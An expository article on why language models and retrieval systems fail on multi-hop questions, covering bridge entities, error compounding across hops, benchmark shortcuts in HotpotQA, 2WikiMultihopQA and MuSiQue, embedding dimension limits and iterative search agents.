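# Multi-hop reasoning failures in language models: tracing dependencies across documents and code files

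## Multi-hop questions and how systems answer them

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on a chain of facts in different places, usually separate documents or code files. The reader uses each fact to look up the next until they reach the answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, face such questions when they work with a company's records, a body of research or a large piece of software. They fail in several ways, and a wrong answer alone is rarely enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

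Take an invented question: who is mayor of the town where the architect of Halden Bridge was born? Three short documents hold the facts.

- Document A: "Halden Bridge opened in 1931. Its architect was Clara Voss."
- Document B: "Clara Voss, architect, was born in Elmsted."
- Document C: "Elmsted is a market town. Its mayor is Peter Lund."

Each lookup is a hop, so this question has three. The first hop starts from the question, and each later one uses the result of the hop before. Clara Voss and Elmsted are the bridge entities, the intermediate answers that link one hop to the next and that the question usually leaves unnamed. The term "bridge entity" comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), whose example asked when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, with Thom Yorke as the bridge. The meaning of "hop" varies a little between papers. *Natural Language Reasoning,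 A Survey* (2023) counts the texts a question draws on rather than the inference steps, so "who is older, A or B?" has two hops even though neither lookup needs the other.

Code has chains of the same kind. Here is a small invented program:

```
# checkout.py
from pricing import get_rate
def total(price):
    return price * (1 + get_rate())

# pricing/__init__.py
from .regional import get_rate

# pricing/regional.py
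import json
def get_rate():
    with open("rates.json") as f:
        return json.load(f)["rate"]

# rates.json
{"rate": 0.25}

# rates_old.json   (no other file uses it)
{"rate": 0.20}
```

The task is to predict the total for a price of 100. `checkout.py` imports a function from the `pricing` folder, whose `__init__.py` re-exports it from `regional.py`. The function reads a rate of 25% from `rates.json`, so the total is 125. A system that finds `rates_old.json` first and stops there uses a rate of 20% and predicts 120.

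### The parts of a question-answering system

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model runs its whole input through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. This run is called a forward pass. The system picks a token, appends it to the input and starts the next pass. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026) describes reasoning in a language model as this prediction repeated. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, and it has to hold the question, any supplied documents and the model's own output so far. Anything else the model knows is stored in its parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards.

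A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a multi-hop question, once the model has written "the architect was Clara Voss", the name is in the context and later forward passes can use it. A model that answers immediately has to work out and use both the architect and the town inside the forward pass, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Most document collections are too large for any context window, so systems search them first. Many search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. The system computes an embedding for the question, fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings, and puts them in the context. This is retrieval-augmented generation. Its basic form is single-pass retrieval, in which the system searches once using the original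 question and then answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this is weak for chained questions because what the later steps need depends on what the earlier steps find. The Halden question, for example, contains neither "Voss" nor "Elmsted". Iterative retrieval searches repeatedly, and each new query can use what the earlier ones found.

### Where a chain breaks

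A chain can fail in four ways. The search may never fetch document C. The model may have document C in its context but miss the sentence about the mayor. It may find all three facts but combine them incorrectly, for example by naming the mayor of the town where the bridge stands. Or it may answer with the first mayor it finds, before connecting that person to the architect.

Telling these failures apart requires a record of what a correct answer needs. Benchmark makers provide one by marking gold passages, which are necessary for the answer, and they usually add distractors, which look relevant but are not needed. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) used these marks to sort 6,401 single hops from MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions over Wikipedia. The system tested ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and retrieved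 three passages per hop by keyword search. Retrieval failed on 30.7% of hops, meaning the gold passage was missing. Another 27.3% were extraction failures, in which the gold passage was retrieved but the same model, prompted separately as a judge, found that the retrieved text did not yield the fact.

The extraction figure needs careful interpretation. Under a stricter count that matched gold passages hop by hop, instead of pooling everything fetched so far, Mo and colleagues found 598 extraction failures, about 9% of hops. Some of these failures come from the text itself, so a better reader would not fix them. In one example, the gold passage does not give the name needed for that step. On hops where a different search method also fetched the gold passage, 77% of the failures persisted.

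In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent got 551 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions wrong, and in 382 of those cases (69%) at least one gold passage never appeared in the search results. When they gave the agent a running checklist of unanswered sub-questions and left the search engine unchanged, such cases fell to 234, so the agent could have found many of the missing passages with queries it hadn't made. Total wrong answers fell only to 533. Reasoning errors, which include declaring a sub-question settled before the evidence supports it, rose from 9% to 26% of the failures. Part of that rise comes from how the errors were recorded, since only the checklist shows when the agent considers a step done. Even so, stopping too early is clearly a separate failure that becomes more visible when search improves.

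The share of errors caused by retrieval varies by system. *PRISM* (2025) reports that about 53% of its wrong MuSiQue answers came despite complete retrieval. On scientific questions, *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) attributes 58.6% of errors, averaged over models, to misused evidence in runs where the search had returned every needed hop. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) examines 50 wrong MuSiQue answers from a system that runs on Gemini 3 Flash and plans its sub-questions in advance. Retrieval caused only 8 of the errors, a wrong plan caused 13, and wrong conclusions from sufficient evidence caused 23. The other 6 were faults in the question set, such as two towns called Atlanta. Whether retrieval is the main bottleneck therefore depends on the search method and model, and the later stages matter more as search improves. Failures at the joining stage are measured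 by the compositionality gap, which is the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it answers every single hop correctly.

### How errors compound

Suppose each hop succeeds 90% of the time and the hops are independent. A four-hop chain then succeeds with probability

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561,$$

or about 66%. In general the figure is $p^k$ for $k$ hops at a success rate of $p$ each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) extends the sum to long runs: at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

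Real scores can follow this curve fairly well. In *MuSiQue*, the paper that introduced that question set, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tested a model that split each question into single hops and answered them in order. It scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions of two, three and four hops. A constant success rate of 76% per hop would fit the first score and predict about 44 and 34 for the other two. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, so this comparison is rough. A second model, which read everything at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which would be unlikely if it were following the chain.

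Independence is only an approximation. What always holds is the chain rule,

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ hops right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{hop } i \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier hops right}),$$

and the factors need not be equal. Questions differ in difficulty, for one thing. If half of all questions have hops that never fail and the other half have hops that succeed 80% of the time, the average per hop is still 90%, yet about 70% of four-hop chains succeed. Later hops also tend to be harder. In the MuSiQue runs of Mo and colleagues, the passages gathered so far contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first hops and 18.5% of fourth hops.

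Models are also more likely to make an error after a previous one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, on tasks where the model has to keep track of a changing state. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) concludes from this kind of dependence that $p^k$ overstates how long accuracy lasts. That does not follow for a flawless chain, because the chain rule uses only the error rates after a correct history. The dependence does affect whether a run can recover from a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in models' histories, and later accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, but Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking did not show the effect. A system can beat $p^k$ by noticing its mistake and going back, or by reaching the answer without following the chain.

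### How the question sets were built, and how models got round them

HotpotQA set the pattern for research on multi-hop questions. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, where one paragraph linked to the other article. The subject of the linked article was the bridge entity. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs and marked the sentences that supported the answer. Other questions compared two items from the same list, such as two basketball players. In the standard test, the model gets the 2 gold paragraphs shuffled among 8 distractors, which a word-matching search selects for their similarity to the question. In a harder version, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

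A question written to need two paragraphs may be answerable from one. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model on BERT, a 2018 language model, that read each paragraph separately and so could not connect two of them. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, the usual measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when the best system on the leaderboard scored just under 70. One question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs described an animal, so the question could be answered without information about the reserve. Of 100 bridge questions that the researchers checked by hand, 27 required more than one hop. Another 35 could be answered by matching the type of thing asked for, as in the animal example, and 26 contained so much redundant detail that part of the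 question was enough.

The Halden question has the same flaw. Only Document C mentions a mayor, so a program that searches for a mayor will find Peter Lund without any information about the bridge. The code example is less vulnerable to this shortcut because `rates_old.json` contains a second rate, and only the chain of imports determines which one applies.

Models can answer some multi-hop questions without connecting the supporting facts. To test whether ordinary models do this, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, ran a model twice on each question, removing a different one of the two supporting facts each time, and kept the more confident answer. Any score earned this way does not depend on connecting the facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points remained as evidence of connected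 reasoning.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA from a database to try to guarantee that each required multiple hops. They filled hand-made templates with linked facts from Wikidata, the structured companion of Wikipedia, and kept a bridge question only if the first article mentioned the bridge entity and did not contain the answer. They also used 28 logical rules, such as that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, to produce short questions that give no hint of the person in between. Each question comes with the database facts that form its chain. The single-paragraph method still scored 55.9 F1, against 64.6 on HotpotQA in the same experiment.

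Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. To block shortcuts, they deleted this bridge entity from the second question, so that "who is mayor of Elmsted?" would become "who is mayor of ___?", and gave the result to trained models along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. They discarded the pair if the models could still find the answer. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. A similar filter removed first questions that models could answer without any text. They used the surviving pairs to build chains and branching structures of up to four hops, which crowd workers phrased as natural questions.

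Each question also comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so their style doesn't distinguish them from the relevant ones. No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training questions recurs in the test questions. This separation mattered most. A model limited to one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 with both the separation and the bridge-deletion filter in place, 59.2 without the filter, and 85.1 with a random split. A harder version of the set pairs every question with an unanswerable twin, whose paragraphs lack one of the needed facts, and a model gets credit only if it tells the two apart. The blocking is still incomplete, since about a fifth of the second questions failed the filter when it was reapplied to the finished set with newly trained models.

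| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Source of the questions | crowd workers reading linked articles | templates filled from Wikidata | single-hop questions joined in chains |
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Paragraphs supplied | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One-paragraph model, F1 (Trivedi and colleagues) | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with no documents, exact match (Jenkins and colleagues) | 39.5% | 39.6% | 17.8% |

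The last row shows a newer way to answer without following the chain. All three sets draw on Wikipedia, which is in large models' training data. Jenkins and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact expected answer to about four in ten HotpotQA questions without any documents. They attribute this largely to memory and describe HotpotQA as increasingly regarded as nearly solved. MuSiQue is less affected, but more than one in six of its answers still need no retrieval, so a system's score on it reflects both the information it retrieved and what its model had already learned.

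## Why one round of retrieval misses later evidence

Single-pass retrieval scores every passage against the original question, so it finds text that resembles the question. The passage needed for a later hop may have little in common with the question.

### From documents to a top k

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the documents into passages, often a paragraph each.
2. Compute an embedding for every passage and store it. The system does this once, before any question arrives.
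3. Compute an embedding for the question.
4. Score each passage by how closely its embedding $p$ matches the question's embedding $q$. The usual score is cosine similarity, $\frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
5. Give the language model the $k$ passages with the highest scores, often five or ten.

The system embeds each passage separately, so the embedding of a page about Elmsted cannot reflect that a future question will involve Clara Voss, who was born there.

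BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose some of their score because they are more likely to match by chance. BM25 is good at finding an exact name, but it can't match "glasses" with "spectacles", as embeddings can.

### The missing bridge

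Suppose the three Halden documents are in a larger collection that also has pages on 500 other towns and their mayors. With invented scores, the ranking for "who is mayor of the town where the architect of Halden Bridge was born?" might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document A: Halden Bridge and its architect, Clara Voss | 0.82 |
| 2 | "The mayor of Halden reopened the bridge after repairs." | 0.74 |
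| 3 | "The architect of Corran Bridge was born in the town of Kell." | 0.69 |
| 4 | Document B: Clara Voss, born in Elmsted | 0.51 |
| 5–505 | Document C (Elmsted and its mayor) and the 500 other town pages | about 0.40 |

With $k = 3$, the model gets Document A and two distractors. Document C shares the words "mayor" and "town" with the question, but so do the other 500 town pages, and nothing in the question favors Elmsted. If the order of those pages is effectively random, the top 20 will include Document C about 3% of the time, and $k$ would have to be 255 for a 50% chance. BM25 does no better, because the question doesn't contain "Elmsted", the word that would single out Document C.

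Retrieval is even harder in the code example, where the question asks for the total that `checkout.py` gives for a price of 100. That file might score 0.76 and `pricing/__init__.py` 0.42, while `rates.json`, which contains only the word "rate" and a number, scores 0.21. In a real repository, dozens of files about prices, invoices and receipts would rank above `rates.json`. Adding "rate" to the query would not distinguish it from `rates_old.json`, which matches equally well.

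*Read the Route* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, the question "Where did the author of Princeps Pastorum die?" The question doesn't name the author, Pope John XXIII, so a search usually finds the passage about the text but rarely his biography.

Training an embedding model on multi-hop questions did not improve one-round retrieval in an experiment by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, they tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small embedding model from 2025, on MuSiQue and measured recall, the share of a question's gold passages that appear in the top $k$. Fine-tuning the model to search with the question alone left recall in the top five at 54.6%, compared with 55.1% before. When they trained it to search repeatedly, with the passages found so far added to the question, recall reached 69.9%. Both training sets had only 1,800 questions,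 so the difference came mostly from the information in the query.

### Recall by number of hops

Liu and colleagues measured one-round retrieval with NV-Embed-v2, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model from 2024, using 800 MuSiQue questions and searching a collection of 11,656 passages. Qiu and colleagues used the same collection with 1,000 questions. All figures below are for the top five retrieved passages.

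| Retriever | Measure | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 (Liu and colleagues) | recall | 78.2% | 69.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Qiu and colleagues) | recall | 63.3% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | questions with every gold passage | 32.2% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| BM25 (Qiu and colleagues) | recall | 51.0% | 39.8% | 26.5% |
| BM25 | questions with every gold passage | 17.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

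Recall falls with each added hop for all three retrievers, partly because a four-hop question needs evidence in four of the five retrieved results.

Recall also makes retrieval look better than it is for chained questions, which usually need every gold passage. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (Bacellar, 2026) reports a separate run of NV-Embed-v2 that found at least one gold passage in the top five for 98.5% of MuSiQue questions, but all of them for only 37.6%. The smaller Qwen model shows the same pattern on two-hop questions. Its recall of 63.3% means it found 1.27 of the two gold passages on average. It found both for 32.2% of questions, so it must have found exactly one for about 62% and neither for about 6%.

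Results are worse in larger collections. Qiu and colleagues built chains of three to five pages from HotpotQA's Wikipedia material and searched 554,812 passages. The Qwen model put the full chain in its top ten results for 1.0% of questions. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing every question whose last passage BM25 could find from the question alone.

### What a larger k costs

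Fetching more passages recovers some of the missing evidence, but most of the added passages are distractors. Based on the recall figures above, the Qwen model's top five passages included about 1.4 gold passages and 3.6 distractors per question. Fetching ten passages instead of five raised recall from 55.1% to 62.4%. That is roughly one more gold passage for every five questions, out of 25 passages added. The share of questions with complete evidence rose from 18.9% to 27.1%, so nearly three quarters still lacked at least one gold passage.

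The extra text also costs money and takes time to process, and distractors can make the answer worse. In a small test by Bacellar, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, gave worse answers with 20 passages that included all the gold ones than with ten passages from a better search that sometimes missed a gold passage.

Many systems fetch a long list of passages, then use a slower model, called a reranker, to reorder it so that only the best few go to the language model. A standard reranker reads the question with one passage at a time, so it cannot use Document A to recognize that Document B matters. On Bacellar's 66 test questions, adding a standard reranker cut the share of questions with all gold passages in the top ten from 57.6% to 1.5%. Those questions were specially selected, so the drop may not be as large on others.

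A reranker that reads the passages together has a better chance of ranking later evidence highly. Liu and colleagues tried two that reordered NV-Embed-v2's top 20 passages by a small language model's attention to each one. One raised the share of MuSiQue questions with complete evidence in the top five from 38.9% to 48.0%, and the other lowered it to 36.5%. Neither could recover a passage that the original search had ranked below 20th.

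### What the embedding dimension limits

Embedding search has another limit, even when a question names everything it asks about. An embedding has a fixed number of entries, its dimension, which restricts the sets of documents a query can return as its top $k$. For example, in two dimensions, if four documents lie on a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the two closest to any query on the circle are always next to each other, so no query can return documents 1 and 3 as its top two.

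Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, generalize this with a quantity called sign rank. The argument runs as follows:

1. Draw a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Write +1 where the document is relevant and −1 elsewhere.
2. A model with $d$-dimensional embeddings fills a second table with its scores. Each score is the dot product of two lists of $d$ numbers, so this table has rank at most $d$. In other words, scaling and adding at most $d$ of its rows can produce all the others.
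3. Retrieval is perfect if each row has a cutoff with all relevant documents above it and all others below. Subtract each row's cutoff from its scores, and the signs now match the first table. The subtraction raises the rank by at most one.
4. The sign rank of the first table is the lowest rank that any table with its pattern of signs can have. So $d$ must be at least the sign rank minus one.

The strength of this limit depends on the sign rank of realistic tables, which is low. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier results showing that if every set of $k$ documents is the right answer to some query, the sign rank is $2k + 1$ for any collection of more than $3k$ documents. Five dimensions are therefore enough to return any pair of documents from a collection of any size. However, the construction that achieves this separates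 relevant from irrelevant documents by tiny differences in score, which rounding or a small change in wording would erase.

The current version of the paper by Weller and colleagues therefore relies mainly on a second proof, which requires a real gap. Suppose every relevant document must outscore every other document by at least $2\gamma$, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. Two queries with different correct sets must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit in $d$ dimensions. For $n$ documents this gives

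$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, a retriever needs embeddings with at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any possible pair of documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096 dimensions.

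These are minimums, and real models may need more. Bangachev and colleagues showed that a dimension proportional to $k \log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. The required dimension grows only slowly with the size of the collection, which helps explain why embeddings of about 1,000 dimensions work on very large collections.

### The LIMIT dataset

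Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models on many combinations of documents. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?" Each query has exactly two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46. That group forms 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries use nearly all of them.

The best of six embedding models, Promptriever, found 18.9% of the correct documents in its top 100 results, while Qwen3 Embedding found 4.8%. BM25 found 93.6% because the queries and documents use the same words. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the 46 relevant documents with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by almost 90%, below the scores of most of the embedding models. Even with the collection cut to those 46 documents, the best embedding model found only 54.3% of the correct ones in its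 top two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

The dimension limit does not explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best possible query embedding for each question. Recall with these ideal queries was above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained models mostly stayed below 50% on new questions. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, even though their correct documents came from the same 46 documents.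 The document embeddings were usable, but the model did not learn to place new queries near the right ones.

This result carries over to chained questions. A vector close to Document C exists, such as the embedding of "mayor of Elmsted". But to produce it from the Halden question, the embedding model would already have to encode who designed the bridge and where she was born.

LIMIT contains no chains. Every query names the item it asks about, and both correct documents mention that item. Multi-hop questions also need small sets of passages, and by the formula above, the minimum for returning any ten of a million documents is 52 dimensions. BM25's results show that the two problems are separate. It nearly solves LIMIT, but on MuSiQue its top five results contained all the evidence for 9.8% of questions, about half as many as the small Qwen model.

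The dimension limit also applies only to systems that compress each text into one vector. Multi-vector models keep a vector for each token and match the query's tokens to the document's one by one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections a single vector has to be exponentially large to rank documents correctly, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a fine-tuned multi-vector model scored 99.8% on new LIMIT queries. *No More K-means* (2026) reports 98.1% in the top 100 for another multi-vector method. Multi-vector models still compare each passage with the question as the user wrote it, so they do not supply a missing bridge entity.

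### When one search is enough

A single search is fast. On one graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per MuSiQue question for NV-Embed-v2, which generates no text. A system that alternated searches with written reasoning from a 27-billion-parameter model generated 482 tokens and took 11.8 seconds, about 170 times as long. It found complete evidence in the top five results for 49.6% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 38.9% for the single search. On HotpotQA, where it searched at most twice per question, it beat the single search by only two percentage points, 91.8% to 89.8%.

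Single-pass retrieval also gives the answering model less text to read. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 705 tokens per question across six question sets, compared with 2,458 for Search-R1 and 10,745 for IRCoT, two systems that search repeatedly. When all three used BM25, which matches words, the single search did better on Natural Questions, a set of single-hop questions, with an F1 of 56.0 against 47.9 for Search-R1 and 26.4 for IRCoT. On MuSiQue it did far worse, with 25.3 against 41.1 and 44.2. Replacing BM25 with NV-Embed-v2 raised the single search to 46.0 on MuSiQue, slightly above both repeated-search systems with BM25. A better embedding model can therefore improve results as much as extra rounds of search, at least when the repeated searches use BM25.

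One search works well for questions that name everything they ask about, including many that need two documents. "Which opened first, Halden Bridge or Corran Bridge?" contains both names, so each document resembles part of the question and can be found without reading the other. This no longer holds if the question compares the bridges' architects without naming them. Qiu and colleagues included 73 comparisons of this kind, each between three or four entities that take two hops to reach. Neither BM25 nor the Qwen model retrieved all the evidence for any of them in its top ten results, although each comparison needed six to eight passages, which would have filled most of the list.

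## Searching again after each step

Iterative retrieval supplies the missing bridge entity by reading the results of one search before writing the next query. The basic loop is:

1. Write a sub-question about the next missing fact, using the original question and everything found so far.
2. Search with the sub-question.
3. Read the passages that come back and note any answer.
4. Decide whether the facts gathered so far answer the original question.
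5. If they do, write the answer. If not, return to step 1, unless the system has reached its limit on searches.

In symbols, let $Q$ be the original question, $q_i$ the $i$th query and $D_i$ the passages it returns. A language model $M$ writes each query from everything that came before:

$$q_i = M(Q, q_1, D_1, \dots, q_{i-1}, D_{i-1}), \qquad D_i = \text{search}(q_i).$$

Single-pass retrieval is the special case in which $q_1 = Q$ and there is no second query. On the Halden question, the loop should run like this:

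| Round | Sub-question | Passage found | Fact gained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who was the architect of Halden Bridge? | Document A | Clara Voss | continue |
| 2 | Where was Clara Voss born? | Document B | Elmsted | continue |
| 3 | Who is mayor of Elmsted? | Document C | Peter Lund | stop |

The third query contains the word "Elmsted", so even BM25 can now separate Document C from the 500 other town pages. But the searches have to run one after another, since the model can't write the second query until it has the results of the first.

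### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Self-Ask and IRCoT, two early versions of the loop, appeared in 2022 and required no training. Self-Ask prompts a model with worked examples of questions broken into follow-up questions, and a search engine can answer each follow-up. In IRCoT, the model writes one sentence of its chain of thought, such as "The architect of Halden Bridge was Clara Voss", and the system uses that sentence as the next query. In the comparison by Rajesh and colleagues, IRCoT scored about 19 F1 points higher on MuSiQue than a single search with the same BM25 index.

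Search-R1 (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to search. The model searches while attempting many questions, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one, so nobody has to label good sub-questions. However, the reward doesn't identify which search helped, and it is the same for a correct answer from memory as for one based on evidence. In the same comparison, Search-R1 came close to IRCoT on MuSiQue, and across all the question sets it used less than a quarter as many tokens.

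This skill did not carry over to much harder searches. In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions often take dozens of searches. All its searches together returned 9.3% of the reference documents, while Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent built for long searches, found 58.5%.

### Training the retriever for an agent's queries

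Search-R1 trains the model that writes the queries and leaves the search engine unchanged. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, also trained the embedding model behind the search. The difficulty is that a benchmark provides the answer to the whole question but not to the sub-questions that an agent makes up along the way. For each sub-question, the researchers therefore collected 20 candidate passages and tested each in two ways:

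- A 72-billion-parameter language model graded from 0 to 100 how well the passage answered the sub-question.
- The agent continued its run with that passage, and the researchers checked whether its final answer was correct.

The best passage became a positive training example only if it had a grade of at least 60 and led to a correct final answer. The final-answer requirement matters because a passage can answer the sub-question and still mislead the agent. Dropping this requirement lowered the average score by 1.1 points, and dropping the grades lowered it by 1.7. The researchers then retrained the agent with the improved retriever and used the agent's new queries to train the retriever again. A third round did not improve the results further.

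The retriever Agentic-R averaged 45.0% exact match on seven question sets when used by an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The next-best retriever averaged 41.8%. Agentic-R also needed about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue the score rose only from 18.9% to 20.3%, not far above the 17.8% that Gemini 3 Flash reached without any documents.

A loop can also waste searches by finding the same documents repeatedly. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 recorded runs of Tongyi DeepResearch. The agent's first search returned ten new documents, but from the eighth search on, only 3.9 of every ten results were new. More than half of the documents the agent opened appeared again in a later search, often as the top result. An ordinary retriever cannot avoid these repeats because it receives only the current query.

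ITER is an embedding model trained on such runs. Its input includes the original question, the agent's current reasoning, the current sub-question and all earlier ones. A document counts as a positive example if the agent opened it after that query and the agent's later reasoning showed that it helped. Documents that helped at an earlier step count as negative examples, with three times the standard weight, so the model learns to rank a relevant document lower once the agent has used it.

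With Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent, ITER raised the share of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus to 49.2%, from 43.7% with an earlier retriever that was also trained on agents' runs. Without the penalty for used documents, the figure was 43.5%, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. The benefit was much less clear on InfoSeek-Eval, a set of 300 multi-hop questions over Wikipedia, where ITER scored 78.7% and BM25 scored 77.3% with no training. BM25 matches words, so it works best when a query contains the names it needs, as the agent's sub-questions probably did. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions avoid naming things, BM25 scored 31.1%.

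Liu, Ma and colleagues found that giving the retriever earlier queries made results worse, while Chen and colleagues found that it helped. The improvement was about four more correct answers on InfoSeek-Eval and 12 on BrowseComp-Plus, so it may be partly chance. ITER's training also gives the earlier queries a clearer purpose, since they indicate which documents the agent has probably seen.

T-Search is a language model that runs the whole search loop and returns up to ten ranked passages, which another model uses to answer the question. Its training reward is the recall of the final list. Unlike Search-R1's reward, this gives no credit for an answer from memory. Tsymboi and colleagues trained it on synthetic questions and tried to remove those with shortcuts, for example by checking whether one search with the whole question found all the evidence. They kept about 40,000 of 67,000 candidate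 questions.

Across seven English and Russian question sets, T-Search averaged 56.0% recall in its top ten results, compared with 41.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it started from. Both models ran in the software that T-Search was trained to use, which may have favored T-Search. Merging the results of three T-Search runs raised its recall to 61.3%. Adding a reranker to the search engine raised recall to 62.9% with a single run, a larger gain than the two extra runs gave.

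### Which hops fail

Mo and colleagues used MuSiQue to test a Self-Ask loop running on GPT-4.1-mini. At each hop, a judge model checked whether the passages retrieved so far, taken together, answered the benchmark's own sub-question for that hop.

The share of available facts dropped most after the first hop, from 68.5% to 43.7%, then fell to 30.7% at the third hop and 18.5% at the fourth. Part of the decline arises because only the 405 longest questions have a fourth hop, but most of it is what one would expect when each hop depends on the one before.

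In the pooled count, extraction failures were nearly as common as retrieval failures, and the researchers concluded that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved. Their stricter count, which puts extraction failures at about 9% of hops, does not support this. The two counts differ in when a gold passage counts as fetched:

| How gold passages are counted | Gold passage fetched and fact found | Gold passage fetched but fact not found |
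|---|---|---|
| Pooled over the run | 2,690 hops | 1,749 hops |
| Matched to each hop | 2,677 hops | 598 hops |

Pooling adds 1,164 hops with a gold passage, but the judge found the fact in only 13 of them. Under the stricter count, it found the fact in 82% of hops with a gold passage. At that rate, it should have found the fact in about 950 of the added hops if it had read their gold passages. The loop probably fetched most of those passages after the point at which the judge assessed the hop. The model's sub-questions don't have to match the benchmark's, so the loop might not fetch the passage for the second hop until the third search. If so, most of the 1,151 additional "extraction failures" are late retrievals. The stricter count leaves 598 extraction failures among the 3,259 hops where the fact was unavailable, or 18%, which is far from half.

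Even those 598 may not be failures to read. In a check of 200 verdicts, the judge's verdict differed from the human annotators' in 16 cases, and in 12 of those the judge missed a fact that the annotators found. If the sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, about 12% of the judge's "not answerable" verdicts, or nearly 400 hops, would be wrong, probably mostly where the gold passage was present.

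Other cases are faults in the dataset. The researchers searched the collection for other passages that contained the answer to a failed hop, and for 97.7% of MuSiQue's extraction failures, no passage stated the required fact. They take this as a limit on what better retrieval can achieve, and it limits what better reading can achieve just as much. Real document collections also have such gaps, and a system that encounters one should report that the information is missing.

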